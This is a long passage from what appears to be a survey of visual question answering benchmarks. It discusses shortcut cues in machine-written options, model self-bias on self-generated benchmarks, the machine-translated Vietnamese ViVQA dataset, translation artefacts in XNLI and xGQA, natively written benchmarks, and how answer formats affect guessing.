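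The text revealed the answers because Gemini wrote the correct and wrong options differently. It wrote each correct option by rephrasing a label, and each wrong one by inventing a plausible alternative to an answer it already had. A model can use any consistent difference in style between the two to learn which option is the rephrased label, without learning anything about driving. Kulgod and colleagues do not identify which features revealed the answers. *SUREON* (2026), a surgery benchmark paper, lists length, specificity and style as the usual traces in machine-written options, and warns that untrained models underestimate them.

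To fix this, the Zoox researchers reused correct answers from other clips as wrong options instead of writing new ones. For each question, a program picks three other labels and, for each label, copies a correct answer from a clip that has it, changing only the name of the road user. Every option is now a rephrased label, and the same sentence can be right for one clip and wrong for another. This does for answers roughly what balanced pairs do for images. In the table, "image part" means the components of Qwen2-VL-2B that process the video, which the researchers left unchanged in their first experiments.

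| Wrong options and training | With video | Blank video, "not visible" not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Borrowed from other clips | 75.7% | 27.9% |
| Borrowed, image part also trained | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| Borrowed, image part also trained, some options removed early in training | 92.1% | 29.9% |

With borrowed options, the blind score was only 2.9 points above chance. The score with video fell by 18 points, which shows how much the model had relied on the shortcut. Training the part of the model that processes images recovered most of this loss. Removing the options from many questions early in training, so that the model had to write its own answer, recovered most of the rest. The blind score hardly rose, so this time the improvement came from the video.

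The method does not equalise how often each answer is correct. "Agent not visible" is the right answer for 18.8% of the clips, and the other twelve labels for 6% to 8% each. If the program chose wrong labels evenly, "agent not visible" would be correct in about 48% of the questions that offered it, so a model could raise its score by favouring it. The method also needs a fixed set of labels. In a benchmark with varied questions, borrowed answers may be obvious mismatches, as in MM-UPD. The results come from one small model and one task. Kulgod and colleagues suggest that Gemini's unfamiliarity with overhead driving videos may have made its text unusually predictable.

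### Models tested on their own questions

If a model's writing contains traces of how it was produced, that model might be especially good at using them. In the driving study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the options and scored highest when tested without the video, at 38.1%, against 32.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Its lead disappeared with borrowed options. Kulgod and colleagues see this as a sign of model-specific patterns. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably the most capable of the three models, and a more capable model might find any kind of clue more easily. The Gemini family had no clear advantage either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8% and Qwen2-VL-7B 13.9% on a stricter test that shuffled the options and required a right answer every time.

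*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from text-only tasks. Seven models each wrote a benchmark and took all seven. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the group's average score on the same benchmark. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own benchmark minus its ratio on a human-made one. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averaged 50% in mathematics, a model would gain about five percentage points on its own benchmark.

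Most of the advantage came from wrong reference answers. Yuan and colleagues separately measured the effects of a model's wording, its choice of topics and its wrong answers. Wrong answers made up 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while wording made up the least, at 15% and 9%. In visual question answering, a model that mistakes courgettes for cucumbers might write "cucumber" as the reference answer. It would then get full marks for giving the same answer later, while a better model would lose marks for answering "courgette".

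This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did not benefit from writing the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, where people corrected the reference answers. Gemini beat Qwen3.5-9B by 5.0 points on the original questions but trailed it by 6.1 points on the questions Gemini had written from the image alone. The model that marked the answers also belongs to the Qwen family, but it only compared them with the corrected references, which limited how much it could favour Qwen3.5-9B. In SOMA, where people also reviewed the questions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 50.0% and the best Gemini model 47.0%, although a Gemini model had written most of the questions.

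The bias can grow when the same model also marks the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages, translate them into English and score the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program did the scoring, the bias was smaller but still present. The bias was strongest in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models wrote repetitive text, and Gemini showed none in Kurdish, for which more data exists. It is probably weaker in Vietnamese, which is much better represented than Bemba.

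AutoViVQA could have such a bias, because people did not correct most of its reference answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash is among the models tested. Gemini's reported accuracy was only 0.22%, although it reproduced more of the reference words than any other model. The form of its answers would therefore have hidden any advantage from the bias.

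## ViVQA: a benchmark translated by machine and corrected by hand

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) created *ViVQA*, the first Vietnamese VQA dataset, by translating part of COCO-QA from English and having people correct some of the translations. It has 15,000 questions about 10,328 COCO photographs. The researchers tested nine systems before and after the corrections, so their paper shows how much the scores changed, but less clearly why.

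### From an English caption to a Vietnamese question

A typical ViVQA question went through five steps:

1. Someone described a photograph in an English caption.
2. COCO-QA's rules turned the caption into an English question with a one-word answer.
3. Google Translate and Microsoft Translator each produced a Vietnamese version of the question and answer.
4. A program compared the two versions and gave them a similarity score, with a maximum of 1.
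5. If the score was below 0.8, a team of five annotators checked and corrected the translation.

The annotators averaged 6.5 out of 9 on IELTS, a test of English. They followed eight rules. For example, each question had to be a single sentence about something visible in the image, with exactly one correct answer that was one word long. They replaced questions and answers that broke the rules.

Tran and colleagues added these checks after finding that several raw translations were unnatural and hard to understand. For example, "what is the color of the skateboard" is a simple question in English but became ambiguous in Vietnamese. A translation system receives only the text, so it can't use the photograph to choose between two meanings of a word. The same fault could recur in many other questions, because all of COCO-QA's colour questions have the same form. Colour questions make up about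 a fifth of ViVQA, or roughly 3,100 questions.

The finished dataset also has a different mix of question types from COCO-QA. *Fusing Visual and Textual Representations via Multi-layer Fusing Transformers* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2026) lists the types. Location questions make up 23% of ViVQA and 6% of COCO-QA, while object questions make up 42% of ViVQA and 70% of COCO-QA. Tran and colleagues say they picked the images at random, which should have roughly preserved the original mix. They must have selected questions by type, replaced many of them, or classified them differently, but they don't explain which.

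### What agreement between two translators can show

The score in step 4 is the cosine similarity of the two translations. To calculate it, a program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers such as how often each word occurs. The similarity of vectors A and B is

cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. With word counts, the result is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions, in any order, and 0 if they share no words.

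Tran and colleagues don't say what kind of vectors they used. The invented example below uses word counts, with English sentences instead of Vietnamese ones. Suppose one system's version is "what is the color of the skateboard".

| The other system's version | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| what color is the skateboard | 0.89 | passes |
| what is the color of the ski | 0.89 | passes |
| what hue does the board have | 0.41 | goes to annotators |

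The second version is about the wrong object but passes because six of its seven words match. The third means much the same as the original but fails. *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (2019) reports such false alarms in practice, including one caused by two Chinese phrases that both mean "not yet" but use different characters. False alarms only take up the annotators' time, whereas a wrong translation that passes stays in the benchmark. Comparing vectors that represent meaning would handle synonyms better, but the vectors for "skateboard" and "ski" might also be similar.

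A wrong answer is even easier to miss because, according to Tran and colleagues, each vector represents a question together with its answer. Questions average 9.5 words and answers 1.8. If two translations had the same question but completely different answers, and neither translation repeated a word, their similarity by word count would be about 9.5 / 11.3 = 0.84, enough to pass.

As with AutoViVQA's five answers, even perfect agreement would not show that a translation is right. If both systems translate "bat" as the flying animal when the answer is a baseball bat, the item still passes. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *In the Blind* when choosing among the outputs of seven translation models. Their first automatic method appeared to choose text in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh, for 154 of 3,277 documents. Re-ranking the best three candidates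 by how well they agreed reduced this to 87. It could not remove the problem because several candidates in the same wrong language can agree with one another.

Agreement between the two systems is also weak evidence that a translation sounds natural, because both may follow the English wording too closely. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that combining two sets of reference translations still favoured translation-like wording, probably because both sets had the same bias.

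Other faults were already in the English original. COCO-QA's question about red velvet cupcakes has no verb, but two faithful translations of it might still agree closely. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that COCO-QA's grammatical errors made the similarity check less effective. The check also compares the translations only with each other, so it can't detect an answer that doesn't fit the photograph.

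Tran and colleagues don't report how many items scored below 0.8, so it is unclear how much of the dataset anyone corrected. In *DivEMT* (2022), people who edited Google Translate's output left only about 3% of the Vietnamese sentences unchanged, compared with about 25% of the Dutch and Italian ones. Some of those edits were probably matters of taste, and more of COCO-QA's questions may have needed no changes because they are fairly simple. Still, many items above the threshold would probably have benefited from editing.

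Editing doesn't remove every trace of translation. *Post-editese* (2019) found that machine translations corrected by people were simpler and closer to the source language than translations that people wrote from scratch.

### Nine systems before and after the corrections

Eight of the nine systems combine one of four sets of ready-made word representations with either an LSTM network, which processes the question forwards, or a Bi-LSTM, which processes it in both directions. The ninth, which Tran and colleagues propose, is based on HieCoAtt, one of the models that Goyal and colleagues tested on VQA v2.

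| System | Raw translations | After correction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM + W2V | 25.21% | 32.28% | 7.07 |
| LSTM + FastText | 25.85% | 32.99% | 7.14 |
| LSTM + ELMO | 24.62% | 31.54% | 6.92 |
| LSTM + PhoW2Vec | 29.24% | 33.85% | 4.61 |
| Bi-LSTM + W2V | 27.61% | 31.25% | 3.64 |
| Bi-LSTM + FastText | 27.96% | 33.48% | 5.52 |
| Bi-LSTM + ELMO | 27.58% | 32.03% | 4.45 |
| Bi-LSTM + PhoW2Vec | 28.87% | 33.97% | 5.10 |
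| HieCoAtt-based system | 29.19% | 34.96% | 5.77 |

Tran and colleagues write that checking the translations improved their model's performance by 10%, without naming a metric. The accuracy of their own system rose by 5.8 points, or 20% in relative terms. The 10% figure is closer to the gains on another metric, WUPS 0.0, which were between 10.6 and 13.2 points.

WUPS gives partial credit according to how close two words are in a tree of concepts. The 0.0 version is very lenient because it sets no minimum closeness. In Ren and colleagues' tests on the English COCO-QA, giving the most common answer for each question type was right only 7.30% of the time but scored 74.13% on WUPS 0.0. ViVQA's best system scored 77.86%.

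The corrections also changed the ranking. On the raw translations, the LSTM with PhoW2Vec was ahead of Tran and colleagues' system by 0.05 points, which is one or two of the 3,001 test questions. After correction, their system led by one point, and the Bi-LSTM with W2V fell from fifth place to last. Chance may explain some of these changes because the gaps are so small.

Part of the rise in accuracy probably came from correcting bad translations that had lowered the scores. But the annotators changed questions and answers together and replaced some items entirely, so both the training and test data changed.

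Suppose that "white" is the correct answer to 100 questions, and that the raw translations give it as *màu trắng* ("white colour") 60 times and as *trắng* ("white") 40 times. A model that always recognises white objects but can't predict which form the reference uses can score at most 60%, by always choosing the more common form. If the annotators standardise the answers, it scores 100%. But a model that ignores the image and answers "white" to every colour question also gains 40 marks on these questions. The corrections would therefore stop understating the first model's ability while inflating the second model's score.

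A question-only baseline on both versions would help separate these effects, but Tran and colleagues don't give one. On the English COCO-QA, the question-only model scored 37.52%, which is higher than the best score with images on ViVQA. Reweighted to match ViVQA's mix of question types, its score is 38.5%. This is only weak evidence that ViVQA's answers are easy to guess, because the model was trained in a different language and on more than six times as many questions as ViVQA's training set contains.

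The nine systems may also have depended heavily on the wording of the questions, since Tran and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, a skateboard 100 pixels long would shrink to 10. Some of the gain could therefore come from more predictable wording. Tran and colleagues could also have trained systems on the raw translations and tested them on the corrected questions, much as Goyal and colleagues did with VQA v1 and v2. This would have separated the effect of a cleaner test from that of cleaner training data.

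### One-word answers of up to four words

The annotation rules require one-word answers, yet Tran and colleagues report an average length of 1.78 words and a maximum of four. Vietnamese spelling probably explains much of the contradiction. Written Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so *học sinh* ("student") is one word that looks like two.

Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2023) say in *OpenViVQA* that they used a program to join such syllables before counting words. They found 3,276 single words and 6,321 phrases among the ViVQA answers they analysed, which would mean that two-thirds of those answers break the rule.

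This count is doubtful, however. Joining syllables should reduce the average length, but the OpenViVQA paper gives the same averages as Tran and colleagues, 1.8 words per answer and 9.5 per question. The joining step may have failed on ViVQA, or the researchers may have left it out. In either case, many of the supposed phrases would be ordinary two-syllable words, and the number of answers that break the rule remains unknown.

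### Criticism and continued use

In the OpenViVQA paper, which introduces a rival dataset written by people, Nguyen and colleagues argue that ViVQA can't be a reliable benchmark because of the drawbacks of machine translation and a lack of validation. The criticism doesn't come only from outsiders, since Kiet Van Nguyen co-wrote both papers. But the evidence is weak. They print some examples from ViVQA without counting translation errors, and elsewhere in the paper they say that ViVQA's creators did validate the translations by hand.

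Nguyen and colleagues also take the simplicity of ViVQA's answers as proof that the semi-automatic method is ineffective. An average answer in ViVQA has 0.5 grammatical links between its words, compared with 4.8 in OpenViVQA, and none of ViVQA's answers is a full sentence. However, the annotation rules asked for short answers, and COCO-QA's answers were single words before anyone translated them. People wrote the answers in VQA v2, and by the OpenViVQA paper's count 89.41% of those are single words too. ViVQA's simple answers make it a poor test of writing long answers, but they are not evidence of bad translation.

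The OpenViVQA paper also gets ViVQA's source wrong. It names VQA v2 in the text and VQA v1 in a table, which lists 15,000 images and 12,598 questions. Tran and colleagues name COCO-QA, as does the dataset's page at SEACrowd, a collection of Southeast Asian language data. So does *PAT* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023), by two of the OpenViVQA authors. The mistake still appears in *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), which describes ViVQA as adapted from VQA v2, "with limited linguistic naturalness". Readers who believe this may assume that ViVQA inherited VQA v2's balanced pairs, which COCO-QA lacks.

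The AutoViVQA paper by Nguyen and colleagues also criticises ViVQA's language, saying that machine translation affected its precision. This is plausible because the similarity check could miss many faulty translations, but none of these papers measures how common they are. Native speakers could provide an estimate by rating a random sample of questions alongside the images, with separate results for items above and below the 0.8 threshold.

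Researchers have continued to use ViVQA. In *PAT*, Nguyen and Nguyen call it a benchmark and report an accuracy of 60.55%, up from 34.96% in the original ViVQA paper. In October 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and Le reached 64.85% with a new model and described the dataset as the standard in later research. The rise suggests that the low scores of 2021 were due more to weak models than to faulty questions. Tran and colleagues give no human score, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

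Small score differences between the newer models mean little. Nguyen, Nguyen and Le list a model called MCA at 60.76%, 0.21 points above PAT. That gap is about six test questions, so a few faulty reference answers could easily reverse the order.

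## How translated wording changes model scores

The rise in scores after ViVQA's corrections doesn't show how much the wording alone mattered. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers replace the questions but keep the same pictures and reference answers. This can reveal the effect of translation artefacts, which are traits that distinguish translated text from text written directly in the language. A typical example is plainer or less varied wording, which can occur even in a translation without mistakes.

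### Sentence pairs that lose their shared words

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found that translated wording had a large effect in XNLI, a text-only benchmark. XNLI uses the three-way task that Gururangan and colleagues studied, in which the second sentence of a pair must, might or cannot be true given the first. People wrote the pairs in English, and professional translators then translated the two sentences of each pair separately into 14 other languages. If both English sentences contain "couch", the translations may use different words for it. Models trained on English data learn that pairs with many shared words are usually labelled "must be true", so they give this label less often to translated pairs. The label is correct for a third of the pairs. XLM-R, a multilingual model, chose it for 32.4% of the English pairs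 but only 27.0% of the translated ones.

Artetxe and colleagues reduced the problem with round-trip translation. They machine-translated the English training data into Finnish and back, which gave it machine-translated wording. Training on this data raised the average score of RoBERTa, an English model, from 77.7% to 82.3% on test sentences machine-translated into English. Its score on the Vietnamese part rose from 73.8% to 79.0%.

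Artetxe and colleagues had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new examples to check whether translating training data into another language and back improved it in general. On the original Spanish, XLM-R scored 81.0% with ordinary training and 80.8% with round-trip training. After professional translators put the examples into English, it scored 77.5% and 78.8%. Round-trip training clearly helped only when the test was a translation. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI had exaggerated the gap between models' performance in English and in other languages. The effect was weaker in reading-comprehension benchmarks whose translators had seen the question and the relevant text together.

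### English questions after a trip through German

Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021) made similar tests possible for visual question answering with *xGQA*. For each of seven languages, including German and Korean, they had university students who were native speakers translate 12,578 of GQA's English questions, which covered 398 photographs. Another native speaker of each language spot-checked the translations. M3P, a multilingual model trained on GQA's questions only in English, scored 58.43% on the English questions but averaged 20.37% on the translations. Developers therefore often use translate-test, in which a program translates the test questions into English for an English model to answer.

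*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) measures how much this second translation lowers model scores. The researchers trained each of 12 models twice on GQA's 943,000 training questions, once with the original wording and once after the translation model NLLB-200 had translated the questions into German and back. The photographs and answers stayed the same. They also trained on both versions together, with and without a tag marking the translated questions. For translate-test, they used xGQA questions that Google's system had translated into English.

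| Wording of training questions | Original English test | Round-trip English test | Translate-test, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.91% | 50.37% | 51.82% |
| Round-trip | 55.13% | 52.81% | 53.14% |
| Both | 56.52% | | 53.86% |
| Both, with tags | 56.67% | | 53.73% |

Models trained on the original wording lost 6.5 points when the English test questions went through the round trip. This loss could come from mistranslation as well as unfamiliar wording. The first two rows use identical test questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. Training on round-trip questions raised the translate-test average by 1.3 points, with gains ranging from 0.1 for Portuguese to 2.4 for Russian. It also lowered the score on the original English questions by 1.8 points, so the round trip made the training data more like the translated test rather than better in general.

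Training on both versions gave higher translate-test scores than training on either alone, and it lowered the score on the original English by only 0.4 points. The researchers kept the total number of training steps the same, so longer training can't explain the result. With training on the original wording alone, the gap between English and translate-test was 5.1 points. Mixed training closed two points of that gap, or about 40%. The rest may come from mistranslation, or from wording that was still unfamiliar to the model after mixed training.

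### Correct translations that models answer wrongly

Two of the researchers examined English translations of 200 Korean questions to see what kind of translations led to wrong answers. They chose questions that a model called UC2 answered wrongly after ordinary training but correctly after round-trip training. Both versions of the model had answered the English original correctly. More than 60% of the translations contained no crucial error. One Korean question, for example, means "Is that person talking on the phone?", and its English translation was close to a paraphrase of the original.

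This percentage applies only to the selected cases. Both versions of UC2 would often fail on a badly mistranslated question, and the researchers would then have left it out of the sample. Mistranslation could therefore cause a larger share of all failures than of those in the sample. Still, the cases show that a correct paraphrase can be enough to change a model's answer.

The researchers then tested whether the questions that sounded most like translations were the ones that affected model scores. They trained a text classifier to distinguish original GQA questions from round-trip translations, which it did with 87% accuracy, and used the classifier's scores to divide the translated test questions into two halves.

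| Wording of VL-BERT's training questions | Less "human-like" half | More "human-like" half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.60% | 53.56% | 4.96 points |
| Round-trip | 51.98% | 53.85% | 1.87 points |

The less human-like questions may also be harder, or contain more mistakes. But if difficulty alone caused the gap, it should be about the same for both versions of VL-BERT, and it was three points smaller after round-trip training. Unfamiliar wording probably explains most of this difference. Some of it could come from recurring mistranslations, since a model can learn what a mistranslation means if it appears often in training.

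The name "human-like" is misleading because a program generated GQA's original questions from patterns. The classifier measures how closely a question resembles those patterns, so a question that a person wrote freely might also score low. Models trained almost entirely on GQA's patterns may also be unusually sensitive to small changes in wording.

The less human-like questions also used slightly less varied words. Content words, such as nouns and verbs, made up 48.44% of their words, compared with 49.76% in the more human-like half. On average, 92.52% of the words in a less human-like question were distinct, compared with 95.14% in the other half. If these questions are about as long as GQA's average of 8.5 words, that is one extra repeated word in every four or five questions. Longer questions also tend to repeat more words, so it isn't clear that the models did worse because of the less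 varied wording.

The questions in all these tests ended up in English, so the tests don't measure how well a model handles machine-worded Vietnamese. The 12 models were classifiers that had been trained on GQA's questions and chose from its 1,842 answers, which is not how people use current models. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger model, LLaMA-Adapter-V2, but they had also trained it on GQA.

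GPT-4-Vision received no such training. On 300 yes/no questions, it scored 60.67% with the original English questions, 58.28% with English translations from the seven languages, and 63.43% with the questions in those languages. The gap between the two English scores is about seven questions, and mistranslation could explain it. The higher score without translation suggests that a model that can process questions in the seven languages gains little from translating them into English.

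### When training and test text share a translator

Mistranslation and unfamiliar wording tend to lower scores. Translated text can also raise them if the training and test questions come from the same translation system and a model learns that system's characteristic wording. *Translation Deserves Better* provides evidence of this from tests with two families of translation models, M2M-100 and NLLB-200. Each column of the table contains the same xGQA questions in English, worded by a different translator.

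| Wording of training questions | Google | M2M, small | M2M, large | NLLB, small | NLLB, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.92% | 45.64% | 47.79% | 49.53% | 50.62% |
| Round trip by large M2M | 52.31% | 49.37% | 50.43% | 50.94% | 51.48% |
| Round trip by large NLLB | 53.18% | 48.59% | 50.04% | 51.65% | 52.52% |

The choice of translator alone changed the score of models trained on the original wording by up to 6.3 points. Mistranslation probably explains part of this, since the M2M models also did worse than the NLLB models on a standard translation test between German and English.

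On test questions translated by Google, models trained on large NLLB's translations scored 0.9 points higher than models trained on large M2M's. On questions translated by the small M2M model, those trained on large M2M's translations led by 0.8 points. Both gaps are small, but the reversal suggests that models learn patterns specific to a family of translators. Testing only on M2M's translations would give the wrong impression of which training data is better.

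The language of the round trip mattered too. For five of the seven languages, models did best when their training questions had gone through the same language as the test questions. Bengali was practically a tie. Training on questions that had gone through Chinese gave the lowest scores on every version of the test questions, including the Chinese one and the original English, so the Chinese round trip had probably damaged the questions more than the others had.

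Translated reference answers can raise a model's score even if the model stays the same. In one study, researchers had a model caption photographs in English, translated its captions into six languages, and compared them with captions by native speakers. The translated captions scored 0.26 on average on CIDEr, a measure of overlap in wording. The same captions scored 0.375 after a program translated the native speakers' captions into English and back, because this made the reference captions more like machine translations. The same could happen in a VQA benchmark with translated free-form answers, although one-word answers leave less room for it.

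In benchmarks such as ViVQA, the training and test questions went through the same translation process, so these effects favour models trained on the dataset. Such models can learn the translators' habits, while the wording may be unfamiliar to a model that learnt Vietnamese from other text. The model trained on the dataset could score higher without being better at interpreting the images or answering questions that Vietnamese speakers would ask.

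### What a faithful translation keeps

Better translation would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't remove answers that people can guess from the question alone. The best possible score without the image depends only on how common each question wording is, P(q), and how common each answer is for that wording, P(a|q). If every English wording has exactly one translation, no two wordings share a translation, and the same holds for answers, these probabilities don't change, and neither does that score. For example, a perfect Vietnamese version of VQA v1 would still contain questions about clock towers paired with images that nearly always show one.

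Real translations sometimes give different English questions the same wording. The Vietnamese word *đồng hồ*, for example, can mean a clock or a watch. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions asking whether there is a clock, 98 of which have the answer "yes", and 100 asking whether there is a watch, 60 of which have the answer "no". In English, a model that ignores the images and answers "yes" about clocks and "no" about watches scores (98 + 60) / 200 = 79%. If the Vietnamese questions are identical, the model has to give the same answer to all 200, and its highest possible score is (98 + 40) / 200 = 69%, from always answering "yes".

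Merging questions can therefore lower the best question-only score but never raise it. Merging answers has the opposite effect, because one guess then covers cases that used to need different words. Splitting one English answer into several, as with *trắng* and *màu trắng* in the ViVQA example, makes guessing harder.

xGQA uses the same questions in every language and keeps the answers in English, so it has the same distribution of answers as GQA, including the imbalance that remained after GQA was balanced. But a model has to understand the wording of a question to exploit that imbalance. M3P, which was given the photographs, averaged 20.37% across the seven languages, about half of the 41.07% that a network given only the questions scored on English GQA.

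Keeping the answers in English also caused a problem. GQA contains questions such as "Is it red or blue?", where the answer is one of the words in the question. Models did very well on these in English and far worse in the other languages. Pfeiffer and colleagues think the models failed to connect the translated colour word with the English answer. If so, a model could recognise that the object is red, interpret most of the question correctly and still be marked wrong.

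Further training on target-language questions about just 48 photographs raised M3P's score from 24.78% to 43.16% in German and from 19.70% to 38.61% in Korean. The models improved most on the types of question where they had done worst, including questions that offer two alternatives. Many of the original errors thus came from how poorly the models connected the languages, which a little training could partly correct.

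### Questions that start in the local language

Changpinyo, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *MaXM*, started from captions in seven languages, for photographs taken in regions where people speak them. Their method still uses English in the middle. For a Thai caption, it works as follows:

1. A program translates the caption into English.
2. Language models turn it into English questions and answers, and check that the caption supports the answers.
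3. A program translates the questions and answers into Thai.
4. A filter removes an item if its answer doesn't appear in the original caption, with an exception for yes/no questions.
5. Native speakers discard bad questions, rewrite awkward ones and correct the answers.

Before editing, the native speakers rated only 47.4% of a sample of Thai questions and 51.9% of the Chinese ones as correct, compared with 59.1% to 66.5% for the other five languages, including English. The English questions needed no translation, yet only 62.6% were rated correct, so much of the error must have come from generating the questions. Translation may explain why Thai and Chinese did worse. Different people rated each language, so small differences between languages are weak evidence of differences in question quality.

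Answers are especially hard to translate because they are short. Romanian has different forms of "white" for masculine and feminine nouns, and a program that translates the answer in isolation has no information about which object is white. It often produced the masculine *alb* where the caption had the feminine form, and 68% of the questions with that answer failed the filter. In a benchmark without such a check, a model that answered with the right form would lose marks. The filter avoids this, but it makes some kinds of question rarer for purely grammatical reasons.

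MaXM's 2,142 questions differ from one language to another, so a lower score in one language may just mean that its questions are harder. BLIP-2, an English model, scored 48.7% on the English questions but 63.3% on the Hindi ones with translation. xGQA uses the same questions in every language, which makes scores easier to compare across languages, but the questions all inherit GQA's style and Western sources. Researchers still use both benchmarks, for example to test multilingual models in *Centurio* (2025).

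*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents about 10,000 questions in 31 languages, chosen to represent the cultures of 30 countries. According to *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), native speakers and cultural experts helped collect the data, and models can receive the questions in English or in the local language. Questions first written in the local language need not copy English wording or answer patterns. But comparing the two versions still involves translation, because one must be a translation of the other. If a model scores higher in English, it may have a weaker grasp of the local language, or the English wording may be easier.

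### Natively written questions and current models

Native speakers wrote the questions in two recent benchmarks, but models differ greatly in how well they can answer them without the picture. The Polish benchmark PoVisLE, from *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, has 2,366 questions about 1,117 photographs. The questions were written in Polish without templates, and nearly 30% of the photographs come from the writers' private collections. The writers could see the pictures, as in VQA v1, but the team also ran models on the questions alone and rewrote or removed those the models could answer.

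Six of the strongest models scored between 17.89% and 31.80% on the final test without the photographs, compared with 58.25% to 71.45% with them. Random guessing would score 16.79%. The low scores without the photographs are a good sign for the benchmark, but they reflect the removal of guessable questions as well as the decision to write in Polish. On multiple-choice questions, the best model still scored 29.08% without the photograph. Guessing would score only 0.38% on these questions, because a model has to choose the right answer in every rotation of the options.

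*VMMU*, a Vietnamese benchmark, shows that native questions can be much easier to answer from the text. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) took 2,548 multiple-choice questions from sources such as the national school-leaving exam and driving tests, removed those that were only screenshots of text, and had native speakers check the rest. Without the images, five closed models averaged 51.47%, about twice the 25.92% expected from guessing. Gemini-3-Pro scored 64.01%.

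Dang and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to subject knowledge and the elimination of implausible options. They judged that only 185 questions could be answered from the text alone, yet all five models answered the same 497 questions correctly without the picture. At least 312 of those questions therefore supposedly required the picture, and luck can explain very few of the correct answers to them. Exam writers expect students to see the diagram, so they have little reason to check whether the question can be answered without it.

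Both teams also translated some of their questions into English and tested models with the pictures. In PoVisLE, a language model translated 465 questions into English and German, and people corrected the translations. Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest model, lost about 7 points in each language. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from the same family, gained 8.29 points in English and 6.08 in German. The PoVisLE team suggests that weaker models benefit from a language that is more common in their training data. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was strong in Polish and still improved in English.

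Translation can change what a question tests as well as its wording, so the PoVisLE result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The sample had 15 questions from each of 31 categories, eight of which concern language, such as Polish grammar, spelling and dialects. About a quarter of the questions were therefore about the language that translation replaced. Models also had to answer open-ended questions in Polish, whatever the language of the prompt.

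In VMMU, the average score of five closed models on 210 questions fell from 78.09% in Vietnamese to 75.62% in English. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 6.19 points, while Sonnet-4.0 gained 1.91. The team also translated the labels inside the pictures, and native speakers checked everything. Dang and colleagues attribute the drop to local terms that have no exact English equivalent, for example in traffic rules and geography. OpenAI's o3, which had translated the question text, still lost 3.33 points, so there is no sign that its own wording raised its score.

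The average loss of 2.47 points amounts to about five questions. Dang and colleagues repeated an evaluation on 210 questions five times without changing the language, and reported that scores varied by about ±3.5 points on average. The results therefore suggest a loss in English but do not firmly establish it, even though the scores of four of the five models changed in the same direction.

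## Classification, multiple-choice and free-form answers

Benchmark builders must also decide what form answers take. A model can choose from one long list shared by all questions, choose from a few options given with each question, or write its own answer. The format affects how much a model can gain by guessing and how often it loses marks for a correct answer.

### Choosing from a list of frequent answers

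The best model in the original VQA paper was a classifier. It gave a score to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, then converted the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer a = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all 1,000 answers

During training, the penalty for each question is −log(probability of the correct answer). If the model can't tell a group of questions apart, perhaps because its summary of the photograph contains nothing useful for counting, it has to give them all the same probabilities. The average penalty is then lowest when these probabilities equal the frequencies of the answers in the group. In VQA v1, "2" is the answer to 39% of the "How many" questions, so a model that can't count does best by giving "2" a probability of 0.39, and it will answer "2" every time.

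A model that can count a little still needs strong evidence to give a rare answer. If "7" were correct for 1% of these questions, it would be more probable than "2" only if what the model detected in the photograph was over 39 times as likely with seven objects as with two. Agrawal and colleagues found that their model did well on questions with answers such as "tennis" and "bathroom", less well on "1", "2" and "3", and particularly badly on "5" to "8" and "10". Learning the frequencies would produce this pattern, although larger numbers of objects are also harder to count.

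Models that generate answers word by word usually train with the same kind of penalty, applied to each word. They too can learn that "two" is a likely answer to "How many", so training still rewards guessing common answers even without a fixed answer list.

The list does impose a ceiling on scores. People gave 23,234 different one-word answers to the questions about photographs, and the 1,000 on the list account for 82.67% of all the answers given. A classifier's highest possible score can differ from that share because each question has ten answers. If the list contained "cubed" but not "diced", for example, the model could still earn 0.67 on the vegetable question. In a benchmark with one reference answer per question, the ceiling is the share of reference answers that are on the list. A longer list raises the ceiling, but each added answer has few training examples, so the model is unlikely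 to choose it.

Classification also has an advantage under exact match, because a classifier whose answer list includes "usa" but not "american" can't lose marks by answering "american". Mañas and colleagues point out that VQA accuracy was effective while researchers mostly trained and tested models on similar data, since the models could adapt to the expected answers. It became too strict once researchers began testing models on benchmarks that the models had not been trained on.

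### Options that help a model guess

The multiple-choice version of VQA v1 shows how much a list of options can help a model that receives no image. The table compares the question-only network with the matching network that received images.

| Type of answer | Question only, open-ended | Question only, 18 options | With image, open-ended | With image, 18 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.39% | 55.88% | 57.75% | 62.70% |
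| Yes/no | 78.41% | 78.45% | 80.50% | 80.52% |
| Number | 34.68% | 35.91% | 36.77% | 38.22% |
| Other | 30.03% | 41.13% | 43.08% | 53.01% |

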